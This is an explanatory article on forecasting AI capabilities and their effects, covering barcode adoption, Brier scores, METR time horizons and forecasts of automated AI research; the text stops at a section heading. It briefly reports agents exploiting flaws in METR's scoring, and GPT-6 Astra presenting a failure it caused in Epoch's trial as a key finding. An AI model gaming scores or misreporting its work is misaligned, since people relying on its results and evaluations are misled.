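# Forecasting When AI Capabilities Arrive and When Their Effects Follow

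## Capabilities, effects and the time between them

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do particular kinds of work, and when that ability will change anything outside the laboratory. Governments plan laws and companies plan investments around these estimates. A capability milestone is a specific ability, such as reading chest X-rays as accurately as a specialist, defined so that anyone can tell whether an AI system has reached it. An effect is a measurable change that results from people using a capability, such as shorter waits for a diagnosis. The lag is the time from a capability milestone to a stated effect, and it can range from months to decades.

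People often use AI "timelines" to mean different dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the time until a system with particular capabilities exists and the time until some impact in the physical world. The choice of date can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably explains part of the gap too, since they also report that a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same.

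### Four dates in the history of the barcode

Four dates are useful to distinguish for any technology. The first demonstration shows that the technology can work, usually under favourable conditions. A reliable product is one that customers can buy and use every day without the inventors' help. Wide use begins when a stated share of possible users have adopted the product, and a measured effect is a change that someone has found in data. *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI's effects will unfold over decades, uses similar stages. It pairs each with its own evidence: benchmarks (standard tests of a model) for capabilities, uplift studies (which measure how much faster people work with AI than without it) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that comes last.

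The supermarket barcode is a good example, because all four dates are now in the past and they lie far apart.

Joseph Woodland and Bernard Silver filed a patent on the bar code in 1949. Woodland also built a crude reader at home, though the exact date seems to be unknown. Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Bar Code* describes a machine the size of a desk, with a 500-watt bulb to light the code and an oscilloscope to read it. It allegedly worked to a limited extent. A contemporary evaluation described it as twenty years ahead of its time, because small computers and a bright enough light did not yet exist. That was a good forecast, since the first laser came in 1960 and the first test in a working store began in Cincinnati in July 1972.

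The reliable product is usually dated to 26 June 1974, when a cashier in Troy, Ohio, scanned a pack of chewing gum marked with the Universal Product Code, the numbering standard the grocery industry had agreed on the year before. A stricter reader might pick a later date, because only the scanners of the 1980s coped well with crinkled, wet or damaged codes. This was one reason supermarkets were slow to buy scanners, according to research described in *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014).

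Wide use is even harder to date. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) reports that thirty stores were scanning by the middle of 1975. A year later there were 78 installations, although 4,412 manufacturers had registered for a code. By 1984 about 10,000 stores had scanners, roughly 8% of American grocery stores. But most grocery stores were not supermarkets. Gerena's figures imply about 32,000 supermarkets in the early 1970s, and if nearly all the scanners were in supermarkets, the share of supermarkets with scanners was closer to 30%. A 1974 forecast that "a quarter of stores" would scan within ten years would therefore have been right if "stores" meant supermarkets, but badly wrong if it meant all grocery stores.

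The date of the effect depends on which effect is measured. *Change at the Checkout* (Basker 2015) found that scanners lowered grocery prices by at least 1.4% in their first decade. Basker and Simcoe place the large productivity gains mainly in the 1990s and early 2000s, alongside the growth of big retail chains and after firms at both ends of the supply chain had spent years changing their equipment and organisation. The lag from the first commercial scan was therefore ten years or less for a small fall in prices, and around twenty years or more for the productivity gains.

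Most of that delay came from the economics of adoption and from state laws, and had little to do with whether a scanner could read a code. The consulting firm McKinsey had calculated that scanning would pay only once manufacturers had marked three quarters of their goods and 8,000 supermarkets had installed scanners. By mid-1975 half of the items in a supermarket, by volume, carried the code, but only thirty stores had scanners. Manufacturers and stores each had a reason to wait for the other. A scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars, and borrowing was expensive at the time. By 1976 six states had also passed laws requiring stores with scanners to keep putting a price sticker on every item, which removed part of the saving. Basker's price data fit this account, since states with fewer restrictions contributed more than their share of the fall in prices.

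The industry made its own forecast of the savings, which it expected too soon and greatly underestimated. According to Brown, who worked for the body that administers the code, the industry's economic studies projected savings of over $40 million by the mid-1970s. The savings did not arrive in time, and *Business Week* ran a piece on "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". In 1999 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse Coopers put the savings at $17 billion a year. That figure comes from an anniversary study and may be generous, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the original projection.

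### What makes a forecast checkable

Nobody can score the claim that AI will soon transform medicine, because it gives no date and no test of what would count. A checkable forecast needs a milestone that two people who disagree would recognise in the same way. It needs a probability. And it needs resolution rules, which fix in advance who will settle the question, when, and from what evidence. (Resolution means settling a forecasting question by comparing it with what happened.)

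A forecast of when something will happen should ideally be a full probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible years and "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. It is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people with a median of 2035 should make quite different plans if one thinks 2033 to 2037 very likely and the other would not be surprised by 2028 or 2060.

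The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. One of its questions has all the parts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out:

- The milestone is a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
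- The question resolves "yes" if more than half of the panel agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.
- The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming that it does happen, experts put the median year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The years in that answer are a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. They are easily misread as plain predictions. Someone who held these numbers would give the milestone only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065. The resolution rule also has a weakness, because it uses a vote instead of a measurement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* goes further and doubts that people will necessarily know, even afterwards, whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence.

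Conditional forecasts help separate disagreements about capabilities from disagreements about effects. In a small pilot, the evaluation group METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast progress would be, and what society would look like, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. Two people who expect the results in different years can still compare what they think would follow. But nobody can score such a forecast unless its condition comes true.

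The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the average is 0.18. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that, despite the large error on the second event.

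Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. The same method works for forecasts about dates if they are split into yes-or-no questions, such as "Will it happen by the end of 2028?" and "Will it happen by the end of 2030?"

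Telling forecasters apart by this score takes many resolved questions. If every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, the scores of a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60% will differ on average by 0.01 per question. Chance variation is much larger than that, so it takes over 300 independent questions before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. The shortage is bound to be worst for effects that take decades.

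### Five ways to make a forecast

Forecasters of AI rely on five main methods, and each has a range over which it works best.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, calls extending a trend the most widely used statistical technique. The forecaster plots past measurements and continues the line. This is reasonable over months and perhaps a year or two, while the money, chips and data behind the trend are likely to keep coming.

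Over several years, one of the inputs to AI progress may run short, or AI may begin to speed up its own development. It then makes more sense to model the causes of progress. The forecaster lists what drives progress, estimates each driver numerically and calculates the result. Readers can inspect the assumptions, but small errors in them compound.

Testing systems task by task means dividing a job into its parts and trying current AI on each. This is the best guide to the next few months because it shows which parts AI still can't do, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do them.

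Forecasters can survey or interview experts about any period. This is most useful for questions about events years or decades away where there is little to measure, but the answers are sensitive to wording, as the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts suggests.

Comparing AI with past technologies suits forecasts that span decades. The barcode, for example, gives some idea of how long firms take to reorganise and how laws can hinder them. Choosing the comparison is difficult, because a forecaster who wants to predict slow effects can always find a technology that spread slowly. Unlike the barcode, AI might also do some of the adapting itself.

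Capabilities seem easier to forecast than their effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. The guide calls his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but says that those about social effects were, overall, not even in the right direction. One essay by one forecaster is weak evidence, but it fits the history of the barcode, in which engineers solved the technical problem well before stores, suppliers and legislatures had adjusted.

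### Adding up the lags

Forecasters often divide the time until an effect into stages: the years until a reliable product, the years from then until wide use, and the years from then until the effect appears in data. Adding up the median for each stage usually gives the wrong answer, and usually one that is too early.

Suppose that three stages follow one another, and that each takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal chance, independently of the others. The median for each stage is 2 years, and the medians sum to 6. There are 27 equally likely combinations (3 × 3 × 3), with these totals:

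| Total years | Combinations | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 1 | 30% |
| 8 | 3 | 41% |
| 9 | 6 | 63% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 13 | 3 | 85% |
| 14 | 3 | 96% |
| 18 | 1 | 100% |

The median of the total is 9 years, not 6, the sum of the stage medians. The chance of finishing within 6 years is only 8 in 27. A slow stage takes 6 years and the other two take at least a year each, so the chain finishes within 6 years only if no stage is slow. Each stage has a 2 in 3 chance of not being slow, and 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. A stage can take 4 years longer than its median but at most 1 year less. Averages, unlike medians, do add up, so three stages that average 3 years each take 9 years on average.

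The total delay is shorter when the stages overlap. If all three can start at once, the effect arrives when the slowest one finishes, after at most 6 years. The median delay is then 6 years, and there is an 8 in 27 chance that all three finish within 2 years. In most real cases, the stages partly overlap. Manufacturers were printing barcodes while stores were still deciding whether to buy scanners, but retailers could hardly reorganise around sales data before they had collected it.

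If a common cause, such as expensive credit or a restrictive law, instead sets the pace of all three stages, they will all be fast, all middling or all slow. The total is then 3, 6 or 18 years, each with a 1 in 3 chance. The median is 6 years, which in this case equals the sum of the stages' medians. The chance of finishing within 6 years rises from 30% to 67%, but the chance of taking the full 18 years also rises, from about 4% to 33%. The average is still 9 years.

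## Software agents and METR's time horizons

Software is probably the kind of work in which forecasters can follow AI progress most closely, because a computer can check many of the results. Agents are language models that can use tools, such as a command line, and carry out a task over many steps. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced the time horizon as a measure of their capability. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

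METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by how long they take humans because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out single steps. The time a task takes humans also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Forecasters now extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding.

### How METR measures a time horizon

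METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models. The steps are:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear criteria that a program can score.
2. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
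3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and they correct those scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's results. The curve gives a predicted chance of success for a task of any length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

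The curve has this formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the chance that the agent completes it, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 2^(−1.386/β), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4.

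If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts that it will complete 88% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

An agent's time horizon is measured in the time that tasks take people. It is often mistaken for the time that the agent can work by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of success still varies from one two-hour task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people could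 split them up.

METR times people who start with little knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### The trend since 2019

In METR's first measurements, which covered models released between 2019 and early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve (which would reach infinity at a fixed date).

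In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set and compared the doubling times:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
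| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half on the old tasks and by more than half on the new ones. Changing the tasks affected the doubling time less. It lowered the estimates for older models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and raised them for recent ones (by 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

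The next table shows how the 50% time horizon grew. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
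| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range is a little over twice the estimate, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is more than five times the estimate. The range widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best agents could not do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, small changes in the results change the estimate a lot. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

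METR then added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

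The figure of "about a working week" is rough. If its error range were proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the range would run from about 18 to 220 hours, although the longer tasks should have narrowed it.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January version, had already found growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

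### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

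Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. That one release accounted for more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected in the whole year. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Part of the evidence came from outside METR's tests. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) from very precise specifications, and either would have taken a person working alone weeks or months.

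If the best agents were at about 40 hours in November, they had reached the top of Cotra's original range but were still well short of 100 hours. Forty hours is 0.7 doublings above the first median and at least 1.3 below the corrected guess. The comparison is loose, since METR has changed its tasks and companies have released newer models than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the correction seems to have been in the right direction, though it may have gone too far. Cotra relied on a long trend that was already outdated for the first forecast, and on a single new model with an error range of 5 to 66 hours for the correction.

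### From a week to a month

A similar calculation gives a date for agents that can do a month of work. A working week is 40 hours and a working month is about 167 (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Getting from one to the other takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.06 doublings. That is about 7 months at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and about 14 months at the older rate of seven. If the clock starts on 20 November 2026, the trends give these dates:

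| Trend | Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 version, models since 2024 | 89 days | 6.0 | May 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 7.4 | July 2027 |
| January 2026 version, models since 2023 | 131 days | 8.9 | August 2027 |
| Original trend, models since 2019 | 7 months | 14.4 | February 2028 |

Errors in the starting level matter almost as much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But people differ a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that difference would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. At the recent rate, this would move the July 2027 date to February or November of that year.

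Requiring higher reliability delays the date further. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the same doubling times should apply to both. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as for the imaginary agent above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The 80% horizon then needs 4.4 doublings to reach a month, which it would reach in March 2028 at the recent rate and in June 2029 at the older one. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

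These calculations also assume that each doubling is about as hard as the one before. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the tasks may account for some of the horizon's fast growth in those years. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the horizon then grew from about 5 hours to about 40 in roughly a year, which is nearly three more doublings.

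Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month-long project fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. In the full post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also discusses a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a large team would take. On that view, the time horizon, which counts the hours of one person working alone, could begin to grow faster than exponentially.

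### Benchmark tasks and real work

Most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and its original research found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

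METR's figures for how long tasks take people are weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5, and the rest had estimated lengths. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The time horizons of the latest models would then be too short as well, which could change the trend.

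Time horizons also depend heavily on how easily an agent can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It estimates that as of March 2026 the 50% time horizon on these tasks was around 20 times longer than on METR's. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. An agent can write a set of tests and then keep fixing its program until they pass, so single mistakes rarely matter. In two large software projects, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low and they needed occasional reminders. The author thinks that agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their other abilities.

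METR's November update included tests of judgement on tasks relevant to automating AI research. (METR had studied that subject inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.) In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and people also find it hard to design a good evaluation, but the results contrast sharply with those on week-long coding tasks.

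Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch graded the output against the standards it sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

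A score of 65% was still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics.

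Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead Epoch's own index of general capabilities, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. The result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. After an earlier trial in which AI failed every task, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho forecast that AI would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade.

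Defenders of the trend can reply that a low level today is compatible with fast growth. When METR measured time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential trends at different levels. If messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, the gap only delays each milestone by a fixed time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, benchmark scores would imply time horizons for the same models 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would mean a delay of 18 months at the recent rate, or about three years at the older one.

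But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Redwood Research had estimated in the spring that tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times harder than METR's by this measure, and that the gap was not growing quickly. Naam's estimate uses more data, but it compares the companies' figures with horizons converted from a general index of benchmark scores rather than measured directly by METR.

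Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason to expect slower progress on messy work. The three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. If judgement improves at its own, slower rate, the delay will grow with every doubling of the time horizon on METR's tasks, and forecasters will need to measure judgement separately to predict when AI can do messy work.

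## Automating AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If that makes research much faster, time horizons should also grow faster, because each generation of models would help produce the next one sooner. But besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, and models have been slower to acquire that kind of judgement.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published dates for the automation of AI research since April 2025 and has revised them four times. Its members include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 essay about the world of 2026. They forecast three main milestones:

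- An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has an AC or a SAR, because both definitions depend on what the company would prefer. A company with an AC could still keep all its engineers.

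### Four revisions in nineteen months

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to come later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

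The table shows how the forecasts changed. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a "superhuman coder" is a slightly more demanding milestone than an AC.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | One year later than in mid-2024 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Lifland distrusted the group's model, which gave December 2028 |
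| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | A new model |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
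| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 | First published forecast |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

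In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates earlier for several reasons, which they list in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both thought time horizons were doubling faster than they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone makes his AC date about six months earlier.

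The group also compares events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded what the scenario predicted. Uplift bears more directly than revenue on how fast AI will improve itself, though revenue does show that customers find the models useful.

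### The parts of the model

The AI Futures Model, which the group introduced in December 2025, has four main parts.

Effective compute measures a model's capability by the computing power needed to train an equally capable model with the methods of a fixed date. If better methods halve the computing power needed, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips and when researchers improve the software.

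The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the hardest ones remain. An automated coder (AC) arrives when AI can do every coding task.

Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. A team with better taste makes more progress with the same programmers and chips. Lifland's median estimate is that top researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. In the model, AI's taste also improves with effective compute. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

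The last part is a feedback loop in which more capable AI adds coding labour and research taste, speeding up software research. Effective compute then grows faster, which makes AI more capable. In August the group slowed the loop a little, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements.

### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

Until August, the model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an AC would need, or whether any length would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods.

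The revenue method relies on the leading AI company's annualised revenue having grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in an index of AI capabilities. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an AC, then use this pattern to estimate when AI will be capable enough to earn it. The method's weakness is that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

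The group prefers the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no gain in speed. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until an AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. That puts AC 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, away, in May 2028. The date depends heavily on current uplift. An uplift of 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move it to spring 2030, while an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

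Uplift is difficult to measure. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer when they used AI. A larger one, begun in August 2025, showed an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed those who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not time developers reliably when they ran several agents at once.

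Surveys of AI companies' staff give much higher numbers. At Anthropic, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median answer from a group of heavy users and the second is an average from a later survey. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 across all of an employee's work would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought this very unlikely to be true in April.

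Anthropic's staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree.

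METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that avoided the problem of developers who will not work without AI by letting everyone use it. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helps at all. But a computer can easily measure how fast a script runs, and AI is at its best on that kind of task, so choosing what to research may have sped up much less.

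### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

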